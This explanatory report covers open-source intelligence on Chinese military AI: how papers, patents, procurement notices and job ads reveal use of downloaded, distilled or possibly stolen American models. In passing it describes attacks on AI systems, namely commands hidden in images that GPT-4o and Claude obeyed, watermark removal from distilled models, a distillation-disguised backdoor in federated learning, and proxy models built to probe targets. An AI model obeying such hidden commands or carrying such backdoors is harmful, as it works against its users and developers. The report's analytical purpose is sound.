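# Open-source intelligence on foreign AI research, procurement and hiring

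## What is this kind of intelligence, and what would it be looking for?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the practice of drawing conclusions about a country, a company or an army from information that anyone may lawfully read or buy. The term is unrelated to open-source software. *The INT of First Resort*, the 2024–2026 strategy from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), limits it to intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific need. This includes satellite photographs bought from a company but not intercepted telephone calls. OSINT on foreign laboratories is part of science and technology intelligence, which covers what researchers abroad can do now, what they are attempting next, and whose equipment and ideas they depend on.

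Artificial intelligence is well suited to open-source intelligence because much of the field's work is public. Companies publish papers, post models for download and advertise for staff. AI also poses a problem that most older technologies did not. A model takes a company a lot of work and a very large computing bill to produce, but it is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If a foreign government or company were running a copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) that it had neither trained nor received permission to use, could an outsider tell from public records, and how long would it take?

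### The records and the people who read them

Analysts rely mainly on six kinds of record.

| Source | Who creates it | Why it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers at universities, companies and military institutes | Publication earns credit, posts and funding |
| Patents | Inventors and their employers, through a patent office | The law grants protection in exchange for disclosure |
| Released models | AI developers | Developers want users, reputation and outside improvements |
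| Procurement notices | Military and government buyers | Buyers want bids from firms they do not yet know |
| Job advertisements | Employers | Applicants must learn which skills the job takes |
| Careers (profiles, home pages, staff lists) | Researchers and their institutions | Researchers want employers and collaborators to find them |

These records were written for outsiders to read, which explains both why they are candid and why they have gaps. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs) that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, issued in 2023 and 2024. RFPs are public notices that describe what a buyer wants and invite bids. These were strikingly explicit about sensitive military uses, probably because the PLA hoped to attract commercial firms outside the traditional defence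 industry, and those firms had no other way to learn what it needed. The same purpose limits the collection, which contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons systems, and many of the sums are small.

Similarly, a laboratory has to name the skills it lacks in order to hire people who have them, as *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) points out. It has no such reason to disclose how much computing power it owns, and Wu, Denain and Ho could not work that out from the advertisements.

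Much of the public work on China comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024) puts its staff at more than 60, of whom 14 work in data science and engineering. CSET needs these data specialists because no team can read the 200 million articles behind its Map of Science. The map groups papers by their citations to one another, so an analyst can find a cluster of related research without knowing its keywords. It is free on CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, a public platform launched in 2022. The platform's other free tools include a map of patents, a tracker that compares countries' AI research, patenting and investment, and Scout, a guide to Chinese-language writing on science and technology.

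Others work on a smaller scale. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, publishes studies that draw heavily on Chinese-language documents. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, employs the three analysts who read the job advertisements. News agencies do the same by hand. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (March 2026) cited 17 vacancies at the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of its turn towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without human intervention.

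Ready-made databases are a poor substitute for reading in the original language. In a trial that CSET published with the firm Amplyfi in February 2021, machine-learning models searched Chinese-language web data for companies active in AI. Two high-quality commercial databases had not labeled most of the companies the models found as AI-related, so an analyst who started from those databases would have missed them without knowing it.

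Most of the public evidence concerns China, and comparable work on other countries is thinner. CSET found that Russian scientists' English-language publications in AI-related fields increased sixfold between 2010 and 2018, but called such output an imperfect measure of a country's innovation. That count also doesn't help show whether models have been copied, because it stops in 2018, when there was little worth copying in the present sense. Epoch AI applied its job-advertisement method to Western laboratories before using it on Chinese ones.

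### How the United States and China organise the work

The American government has collected open sources systematically since 1941, when it founded the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* recounts that agencies used the service largely for translations of the foreign press. The Open Source Enterprise now does most of this work, and the director of the CIA manages open-source intelligence across all 18 US intelligence organisations.

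CSET compared this system with China's in a study from the winter of 2020–21. It found that US agencies use open sources to "enable" secret reporting, by helping them aim and interpret the classified collection they value more, whereas China puts open sources first. Chinese statutes on monitoring foreign science date to 1958. The Chinese system supported the country's development of nuclear weapons, and China's leaders rely on it for national decisions. It is centrally directed but spread over interlocking organisations at every level of government, with more than a dozen professional journals and about 100,000 staff.

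CSET's *Open-Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis* gives a different number from that last figure, "more than 60,000". The two counts may cover different people, since the higher one includes field operatives and the lower one only open-source collectors and analysts. The United States has nothing comparable on either count. CSET also suggests that language contributes to this difference, because the Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence". That is weak evidence for why an institution developed as it did, and sixty years of state support probably explain more.

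The comparison is relevant to copied models because China's system both tracks foreign technology and transfers it home. CSET therefore argued that an American counterpart would have to monitor those transfers as well as Chinese research, or it would misjudge what China has. CSET proposed a National S&T Analysis Center outside the intelligence agencies, whose legal authorities make it hard to share findings with universities and companies.

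No such centre has appeared in the official plans, though the official language has changed. The 2024–2026 strategy is titled "the INT of first resort", the phrase CSET had used about China ("INT" is shorthand for a branch of intelligence). Its text still mentions enabling other collection before the value of open sources in their own right. Legislation has moved more slowly. The House of Representatives included major OSINT reforms in its 2025 intelligence bill, but the final version left them out, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). A new bill, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed on 20 July 2026, would require the director of national intelligence to tell Congress how much money and how many people the agencies devote to OSINT, figures that Congress presumably lacks now.

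### Three ways to use a model that someone else trained

A language model is a long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, multiplies them by billions of other numbers, called weights, and arrives at a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. In training, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them, often for months on thousands of chips, until the predictions are good. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. The two can use different hardware. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on chips from the American company Nvidia after an attempt with Huawei's chips failed, but uses Huawei's chips to answer users' queries.

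Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has built a model with 560 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, it would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it is harder because the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the operator needs two such servers or has to compress the model.

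Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, by which developers make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In its simplest form the student's developer collects questions *x* and the teacher's answers *y*, then looks for student weights *θ* that make those answers as probable as possible, by minimising

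−Σ log p_θ(*y* | *x*)

over the whole collection. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula. Its answers are enough, and an outsider can buy answers.

An organisation can therefore benefit in three ways from a frontier model it did not train. These ways differ in what the organisation must still supply and in what the original developer can see.

The easiest way to get a model is to download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. The user needs chips and engineers to run it, and some further training to adapt it to a special task. The developer learns almost nothing about who uses the model, because although a hosting site may register a download, one download can serve a whole ministry, and users can pass copies on. If the licence allows the use, the user has little reason to hide it and may well name the model in its own papers or tenders.

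Distilling a closed model takes more work and leaves far more behind. The developer of the student needs a model of its own to improve, chips to train it on, and a great many answers from the teacher. If it gets them through a paid service, every request passes through the provider's computers, and the provider can log the account, the time and the text. From records of this kind Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese laboratories. (China's embassy in Washington dismissed similar accusations from the White House as slander.)

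Provider logs are incomplete. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes how resellers can hide who is querying a model. A laboratory can also buy other customers' conversations with the model from a third party, which is harder to detect than direct querying, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The logs are also private, so an outside analyst learns from them only what a company or government chooses to announce.

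Someone who steals a closed model's weights avoids paying to train a model or going through its provider. The thief still has to get the file out, write or steal software that matches the model's design, and find the chips and staff to run it. The stolen model gets no updates, so the thief must steal again or do its own training to keep up. But when the model runs on the thief's machines, no requests reach the developer, so the developer has no log of its use. The theft itself may leave traces in the developer's private security records. If the thief publishes a modified version, a fingerprint (a measurable feature that survives modification) might tie it to the original.

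These routes can combine. A laboratory can distil an open-weight model on its own servers, with no provider involved, so an absence of suspicious requests does not rule out distillation. A thief can also use a stolen model as the teacher and deploy only the student, so good evidence of distillation does not rule out theft.

### How late a signal comes, and how much it proves

Outsiders learn of an activity after two delays. The publication lag is the time between the activity and its first public trace. The discovery lag is the time between that trace and an outside analyst noticing and reporting it. More analysts can shorten the discovery lag but not the publication lag.

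The PLA's notices show how long discovery can take. They went online between January 2023 and December 2024, and Probasco and colleagues published their analysis in February 2026, about 13 to 37 months later, though others may have spotted individual notices sooner. By then the notices were no longer accessible online, so no one could have repeated the work without saved copies. Analysts can work much faster with job advertisements. Wu and colleagues compared experience requirements using a snapshot of company careers sites from 23 June 2026 and published the next day.

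The publication lag depends on the activity. A procurement notice appears after the decision to buy a system but before anyone uses it, so it gives early warning of use. An organisation that quietly runs stolen weights on its own machines may never leave a public trace.

A prompt signal can still prove very little. The usual measure of its force is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence *E* is if one hypothesis is true than if another is:

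LR = P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)

By Bayes' rule, an analyst should multiply her prior odds of *H*₁ against *H*₂ by this ratio to get her odds after seeing the evidence. If the ratio is 1, her odds stay the same, however striking the evidence is.

The same document can have a high likelihood ratio for one question and a uselessly low one for another. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, advertised for an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" for ByteDance's continued use of Nvidia chips, and they are right, because a company that had abandoned those chips would be unlikely to post such an advertisement. But a similar advertisement from any company is weak evidence that it is running stolen weights, because it would want that engineer whether it had trained, downloaded, distilled or stolen its model. Suppose,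 for illustration, that the probability of the advertisement is 0.9 if the company runs stolen weights and 0.8 if it does not. The ratio is then 1.125, which raises an analyst's initial suspicion from 1 per cent to only 1.1 per cent. A ratio of 50 would raise it to about 34 per cent.

A signal can therefore be true and alarming and still not help distinguish the cases. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others for software to support targeting. A defence planner has good reason to worry about these requests. But if a contractor used a language model to meet such a request, that model could be openly released by a Chinese company, distilled or stolen, and the request would read the same. The requests are alarming because of what the systems would do, which does not affect the ratio.

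An analyst who suspects theft also has to test the evidence against each alternative separately. If a model clearly outperforms everything available for download, that counts against the idea that its owner just downloaded it, but it may not help distinguish theft from distillation or from the owner's own success in training. She can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent under each hypothesis, so ten news stories about one procurement notice count as one signal.

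## What do papers and patents show about the use of foreign models?

Researchers who adapt a language model normally state which one they started from, because readers cannot judge the result otherwise. Papers are therefore the most direct public record of whose models the Chinese military's researchers use. Patents also name models, but less reliably. An analyst has to find the few relevant documents among hundreds of millions and then work out what each one proves.

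### From a database to a reading list

Analysts first merge several databases, because no single one covers everything. Western indexes have limited coverage of Chinese-language journals, and preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) are on separate servers. By October 2021, CSET had merged more than 260 million scientific documents.

Software then removes duplicates, since the same work may exist as a preprint, a revised preprint and a journal article, sometimes with a translated title. It compares identifiers, titles, abstracts, authors and years, and treats records that agree on enough of these as one paper. If the matching rule is too strict, duplicates remain and inflate the count of a country's papers, but a rule that is too loose merges different papers.

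The next step is to decide which papers concern AI. Keywords do this badly, since "neural network" may refer to brain tissue and a paper on image recognition may never contain the words "artificial intelligence". CSET's data scientists instead trained a classifier on preprints whose authors had tagged them by subject, such as robotics or computer vision, and used it to predict the tags of other papers. Two numbers describe the errors of such a classifier:

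precision = AI papers flagged / all papers flagged

recall = AI papers flagged / all AI papers

CSET's James Dunham and colleagues reported a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85 when they published the method in 2020. At those rates, a classifier finds 850 out of 1,000 AI papers and wrongly includes about 174 papers on other subjects. This is good enough for comparing national totals but much less so for finding one revealing paper, which has a 15 per cent chance of being missed at this step. The classifier was also trained on English-language preprints and may do worse on the abstracts of Chinese military journals.

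Attributing papers to institutions takes local knowledge. Many Chinese authors share a name, one institute may appear under several English translations of its name, and some PLA authors give only a five-digit unit number as their affiliation.

Finally, the software clusters the papers by citation to produce CSET's Map of Science. In October 2021 the map had more than 123,000 clusters containing 130 million papers, about half the merged collection. Such a map omits any paper with no citation links to the others, and a short article in a Chinese defence journal is more likely to be omitted than a paper from a big American conference.

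The map can show an analyst which institutes work on distillation and whether that work is growing. To learn whether a team used a particular American model, she has to read the paper, preferably in Chinese, because the model may be named only in the description of the experiment. A citation of the paper that introduced the model shows only that the team knew about it. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found that Chinese writers often use "large model" (*da moxing*) for other systems as well as language models, so Haver counted the term as a reference to generative AI only when something else in the document confirmed it.

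### Downloaded models

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a question-answering model for military intelligence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to adapt a Llama model from the American company Meta to this task through further training (fine-tuning). Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. Beijing's municipal science foundation funded the work. Calling ChatBIT a PLA model is therefore a simplification, though its purpose was plainly military.

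The paper came out in June 2024. Reuters reported on it on 1 November, in a story that the Taipei Times carried. On the same day, Jamestown published Cheung's (2024) analysis, *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Both accounts of ChatBIT are based on the same paper, and Reuters quoted Cheung as its outside expert, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Which version of Llama the team used is less clear than the Reuters story suggests. Reuters reported that it was Llama 2 13B, the version with 13 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and English versions of their abstract, and Haver also describes it as Llama 13B. Zhang and colleagues may just have left out the "2", but the difference matters because Meta released the two models differently. It offered the first LLaMA, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied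 for it, and copies leaked online within about a week. It made Llama 2 available for general download in July 2023. If the team used the first version, it may have worked from a leaked copy, and ChatBIT would then not be a clear example of a system built on an open-weight model.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on all four measures in the abstract. It led by 2.39 points on BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. This is a modest gain over a weak model, and BLEU does not directly test whether an answer is true. Reuters made the result sound more impressive, reporting that ChatBIT outperformed models "about 90 percent as capable" as ChatGPT-4. That figure probably comes from a 2023 claim by Vicuna's developers that their model reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

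Meta was also dismissive. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research there, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were a "drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. She was right about the size of the dataset but understated the value of the method. Fine-tuning someone else's model is attractive because Meta had already paid for the expensive training, and the ChatBIT team inherited its results. A fairer objection is that the team did not state whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

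Besides ChatBIT, Reuters found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. They named the model even though Meta's terms prohibit military use. Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it has few ways to enforce the ban once the weights are public.

### Models named in patents

A model's name in a patent application is weaker evidence that the model was used than its name in a paper. Applicants have to describe an invention well enough for others to carry it out, but they need not have built it. They also benefit from listing many interchangeable components, so that a competitor cannot avoid the patent by swapping one for another.

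Haver drew on patent applications, PLA newspapers, academic papers, procurement records and contractors' own publicity. Haver judged it "very likely" that the PLA and the defence industry had built intelligence tools on foreign models, including models from Meta and OpenAI. Haver did not test whether the technical claims were true, and warned that people who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate.

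The evidence of use is better for Meta's models than for OpenAI's. In October 2024 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on processing satellite imagery with language models. The applicants referred repeatedly to Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, which are downloadable and small enough to run on one good graphics card. A team that had actually tried the models would name specific versions like these. OpenAI's logo also appears several times in the diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the university had used any of OpenAI's tools.

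The models named in a patent application can be a misleading guide to what the applicant used. In an application from September 2024, the Academy of Military Science's Systems Engineering Institute proposed using large and small language models together to summarise open-source intelligence. The application mentions ChatGPT, GPT-4, several Llamas, Anthropic's Claude and three Google DeepMind models called Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind never offered those three to the public, either for download or as a service, so the institute would have had to steal the weights to have them. It is far more likely that the person drafting the application listed well-known models from the research literature. The list is therefore also poor evidence that the institute used ChatGPT or Claude.

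The most detailed plan in the study builds on ChatGLM, an open-weight Chinese model family from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy, part of the state arms maker NORINCO, applied to patent a military language model based on ChatGLM. The model would learn from public sources, informants, intercepted signals, geospatial data and technical data on weapons. Engineers would turn this material into nine datasets, and military specialists would check and supplement the examples for fine-tuning.

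Researchers' names can link documents that a search for model names would not connect. Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT paper's two military authors, is also the first inventor listed on a December 2024 patent application from the same military institute. The application describes a way of turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and it mentions Llama, the international open model BLOOM and three Chinese model families. The two documents date from within about six months of each other, and both concern open-source intelligence and mention Llama. Together they suggest that the institute had a continuing line of work, which neither document would show alone.

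### Distilled models

The researchers who built ChatBIT had the weights of the model they adapted. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, and in July 2026 two reviews described how Chinese researchers had distilled closed American models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) drew on dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. A day later, Reuters published *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents. It reported that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. Cheung doesn't give the search terms or the number of papers checked that showed no distillation, so the examples show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

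*基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏* ("Knowledge distillation of large language models based on chain of thought", 2024), by Li, Pu and colleagues, describes training a small model on a large model's step-by-step reasoning. Four of the five authors were at Xidian University and the fifth was at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. According to Cheung, the large model was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which produced eight answers to each question, and the researchers corrected the weaker answers by hand. Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the ordnance industry, distilled Claude into a classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media.

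*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the example closest to the armed forces. All six authors listed PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing as their employer. They used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train a model with 350 million weights to describe pieces of program code in a sentence. Cheung writes that the unit "may be" part of the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because all unit numbers beginning with 96 belong to that force. This is a reasonable inference about the unit's branch, but it doesn't show what the unit does.

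*Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023) describes a close American precedent for the experiment. In June 2023, the two computer scientists, at the University of Notre Dame, asked GPT-3.5 for one-sentence descriptions of Java methods, which are short blocks of code. They collected 2.15 million descriptions and trained models of several sizes on them. The model they recommended had 350 million weights, took 10.5 hours to train on the full set and could run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. They then showed 15 programmers 30 methods each. The programmers' ratings of the small model and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision. They preferred GPT-3.5's description in 52 per cent of cases and the small model's in 46 per cent.

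The two abstracts are parallel almost sentence by sentence. Both open by defining a code summary and noting that it is usually one sentence long. Both then cover ChatGPT's skill at writing summaries, the objection that programmers would have to send their code to an untrusted third party, and "an alternative" that uses GPT-3.5's output in a process "related to knowledge distillation". Their student models are the same size. Cheung quotes the Chinese paper's finding of no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision, which Su and McMillan also report. The Chinese abstract does not mention Su and McMillan.

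The paper does not prove that the unit queried OpenAI's service, because Su and McMillan had published GPT-3.5's answers as a dataset for anyone to download. The unit may have repeated their experiment with that data or with new queries, or it may have done little beyond adapting the American text. If it used the published data, it did not need to send OpenAI any requests, and OpenAI's logs would contain no record of the work. Su and McMillan had already raised the concern about untrusted third parties on behalf of ordinary software companies, so its appearance in the unit's paper may not reflect military caution.

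Even a complete success would not have given the unit a model comparable to GPT-3.5, because the student model learned only one narrow task. Su and McMillan cite research finding that small models trained for broad imitation of ChatGPT tend to fail on requests unlike those in their training data.

### Checking the reviews against the papers

Cheung's review is useful partly because it has endnotes, and three of the fourteen seem to have changed places. The titles make this clear:

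| Note | What Cheung cites it for | Subject of the paper in the note | Note whose title fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hiding written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, which GPT-4o and Claude obeyed | Attacks on watermarks in neural networks | 13 |
| 10 | Removing watermarks from distilled models | Classifying texts on limited hardware | 9 |
| 13 | Distilling Claude into a classifier for social media | Prompt injection in military command systems | 10 |

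(A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its model or the model's output. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads.) This is an editing slip, and all three claims may well be correct. But anyone who checked the note for the claim about Claude would find a paper about something else, and might wrongly conclude that the distillation never happened.

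Note 4 has a more serious problem, because the paper it cites does not support the claim. Cheung cites the paper for a case in which "concealing a model's origins was an explicit goal", but it describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model by sending in changes to its weights. An attacker among them can send changes that plant a hidden fault, and the paper's method uses distillation to make those changes look normal to the defences. The attacker is hiding sabotage of the shared model, not the model's origins. Cheung's own endnote describes the method correctly. The paper is therefore not evidence that Chinese researchers disguise distilled models. The watermark-removal paper is better evidence for that, once it is cited in the right note.

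The dates in these studies also need checking. Cheung dates one paper, by Air Force Engineering University and other military institutions, to 2026 in the text but to a November 2025 issue in the endnote. Haver dates the ordnance academy's patent filing to December 2024 in the summary, but the body of the study and the patent record both give October. Such errors hardly affect the argument about who used which models, but they would distort an estimate of how long the evidence takes to appear.

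### How late the evidence comes

A team cannot work with a model before its release, so the publication lag is at most the time from the model's release to the paper about using it. The table also shows how long it took for an outside report to appear. Others may have noticed some of these documents earlier without publishing their findings.

| Case | Model released | Document public | Outside report | Release to report |
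|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, if built on Llama 2 | July 2023 | June 2024 | November 2024 | 15 months |
| ChatBIT, if built on the first LLaMA | February 2023 | June 2024 | November 2024 | 20 months |
| Satellite-imagery patent (Llama 2) | July 2023 | By June 2025 | June 2025 | 23 months |
| Unit 96941 (GPT-3.5) | November 2022 | Mid-2025 | July 2026 | 44 months |
| Xidian University (InstructGPT) | January 2022 | Mid-2024 | July 2026 | 54 months |

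Cheung estimates that research takes one to two years to appear in Chinese academic and military journals, about as long as in Western ones, but gives no source for the figure. The cases roughly fit this estimate. If ChatBIT used Llama 2, the team finished and published within 11 months of the model's release. If Unit 96941 used the American dataset from June 2023, its paper came out about two years after GPT-3.5 produced the dataset's answers. Discovery then took another five months for the ChatBIT paper, about a year for the Unit 96941 paper and about two years for the Xidian paper.

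Patent offices, including China's, normally publish an application 18 months after filing unless the applicant asks for earlier publication. The military applications in Haver's study became public sooner. Their owners filed them between late September and mid-December 2024, and Haver had read them by 17 June 2025, less than nine months after the earliest filing. The patent office had already granted the ordnance academy's patent by May. This sample makes publication look somewhat faster than it is, because Haver could not have seen applications from the same months that followed the normal timetable. Those would have become public only between March and June 2026. An application filed in December 2026 might not be published until June 2028.

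After a lag of two to four years, the model described in a paper or patent would be long out of date. The document can still help a historian, or someone who wants to know which institutes have the skills to adapt a model, but it can't show what a rival is running now.

### What gets into print

Researchers publish a project when they want credit for it and their institution allows it. This favours work that is cheap, finished and not very sensitive, such as a small model that summarises Java code. Cheung concludes that the papers show "the floor" of Chinese capabilities, because the better work is newer or secret. That is plausible for the field as a whole, but it assumes that the published results are genuine and the researchers' own. The Unit 96941 paper may show less than it appears to, and Haver's warning about exaggeration applies to the others.

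Selection also affects which models authors name, but breaking a foreign company's terms has not stopped some Chinese researchers from writing about it. The ChatBIT team named Llama although Meta's terms forbade military use, and Unit 96941 named GPT-3.5 although OpenAI prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Cheung also cites a legal scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the American companies' clauses against distillation practically unenforceable and wants Beijing to make foreign firms license their models for distillation at a set fee.

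Stolen weights are different because naming them could end the thief's chance to steal the next version. Meta cannot take Llama back, and OpenAI cannot recall saved answers. But if a paper named a closed model running on a military server, its developer would learn of the theft, look for the leak and probably close it. The authors would also have exposed an intelligence operation for the sake of one publication. If the ChatBIT team did use a leaked copy of the first LLaMA, naming it fits this reasoning, because the leak was already common knowledge.

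The absence of stolen models from the published examples is therefore very weak evidence that none are in use. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some Chinese military institute is running stolen weights, and a 2 per cent chance that a paper would name those weights if an institute were running them. If she finds no such paper, the likelihood ratio is 0.98, and her estimate falls from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent.

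An accidental disclosure would be more informative. A user who reaches a model only through its provider's service can see its answers and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely next words. Only someone with the weights can measure the numbers inside the model as it runs, or change individual weights and record what happens. If Chinese authors published such measurements for a closed American model, theft would be a leading explanation. This would be true even if the paper called it only "a large model" and an analyst had to identify it from its behaviour. Authors aware of this risk could leave those measurements out, and they may stop naming foreign models now that Reuters and Jamestown read their papers.

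One paper in Cheung's review points slightly the other way. A team from Air Force Engineering University and other military institutions distilled several teacher models into a proxy, then built tools to attack the proxy. Cheung thinks the purpose was to improve distillation, but attackers commonly build a proxy when they cannot see inside their real target. They copy the target's behaviour into a model they can inspect, look for weaknesses there and try the same attack on the original. A team that had the target's weights would not need the proxy, which suggests that these researchers did not have the weights of the models they wanted to attack. A better-connected unit might have had them without disclosing it.

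## What do Chinese military procurement notices show?

Procurement notices appear before the buyer has received anything, so they show which models Chinese military units want long before papers do. They are the best public evidence of how quickly the PLA adopted DeepSeek's models after January 2025. They are much less useful for finding a unit that runs a model it should not have.

According to Probasco and colleagues, China's state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technologies the PLA needs for AI, so the PLA seeks out commercial firms under a policy called military-civil fusion. These firms have good reason to answer even small requests. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that winning a public tender can lead to non-public work, including contracts by invitation only. Public tenders therefore serve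 partly as a trial for work that outsiders can't see.

### From request to award

A unit that wants to buy something may publish a statement of intent, a request for quotations or an open tender, all of which CSET calls RFPs. RFPs describe what the system must do, and some also specify the hardware, the delivery date and who may bid. After choosing a supplier, the unit may publish an award notice that names the product and the winner, lists up to three bidders and, in about three-quarters of cases, gives the price.

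RFPs are the better source on technology, and award notices are the better source on suppliers. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) treats awards as signs of capability, since the PLA "ostensibly received" what it paid for. That assumes too much, because a contractor can win a tender and then deliver something that doesn't work. Many requests also have no visible outcome. For 2023 and 2024, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs but only 2,857 AI-related award notices. The gap doesn't measure how many projects failed, because one project can produce several requests and the PLA may not publish every award.

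### How CSET picks out the AI purchases

The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025. Most have nothing to do with AI, and Fedasiuk and colleagues found toilet seats and ball bearings in the same records as combat drones.

For its two studies of 2023 and 2024, CSET first searched procurement notices for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "large model", "target recognition" and "swarm". It then checked the titles of the matching notices against two more lists, one of terms that suggest AI and one of terms that suggest something else, such as "hospital" or "classroom". Separately, CSET used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to assess whether each notice met its definition of an AI purchase. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. CSET used the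 same model to translate the requests for proposals into English. Its researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

The choice of terms matters to anyone looking for a hidden model. "Server" and "GPU" (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) are on the list for titles but not on the starting list, so an order for "GPU servers" that contained no term from the starting list would have dropped out at the start. The starting list includes Huawei's PanGu models but neither DeepSeek nor Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most requests for those models probably also contain a general term such as "large model", but an analyst applying the method to notices from 2025 onwards should still add the names.

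CSET's definition, by contrast, is very broad. It covers data collection and any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, including drones and specialised chips, but excludes medical systems. The counts that follow therefore cover purchases with some possible connection to AI, and only a small part of those purchases concern language models.

### Three studies, from drones to language models

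| CSET study | AI-related documents | Dates of the notices | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 343 contracts, out of 66,207 procurement records | April to November 2020 | Uses and suppliers |
| September 2025 | 2,857 award notices with 1,560 winners | January 2023 to December 2024 | Suppliers and prices |
| February 2026 | More than 9,000 RFPs | January 2023 to December 2024 | What the PLA asked for |

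The oldest study, by Fedasiuk and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because its contracts predate ChatGPT by two years. They searched 18,354 public contracts for 14 broad terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 matches, and discarded 180 that had little to do with AI. Of the remaining 343, 121 concerned autonomous vehicles and 63 concerned intelligence and surveillance. The average price, where the notice gave one, was $240,000.

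Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated from these contracts that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The figure matches 1.9 per cent of an equipment budget of about $86 billion, and the 343 AI contracts were 1.9 per cent of the public total by number. Because the AI contracts were small, their share of the money was probably lower. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the estimate a floor because it leaves out secret projects, which may well cost more, but nobody has measured those. The September 2025 study used a broader definition of AI, and its 2,090 award notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years.

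That later study, by McFaul and colleagues, examines who sells to the PLA, focusing on the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were firms that do not report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts and earned $100.8 million, while state-owned companies earned $242.9 million. CSET reports that AI-related awards grew by 16 per cent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give growth of 20 per cent.

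Many of the requests for proposals in the 2026 study gave contractors only three to six months to finish. To Probasco and colleagues, the short deadlines and small budgets suggest that the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail. One unit wanted a language model to gather "cognitive domain information", material for influencing people's opinions and decisions. Another wanted a language model to search online data for early signs of an epidemic.

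Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague and others combined several techniques. In some requests about satellites, they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they kept the doubtful cases. They also had no information on whether the PLA adopted any of the systems. So the study can't show how much of the PLA's AI work uses language models.

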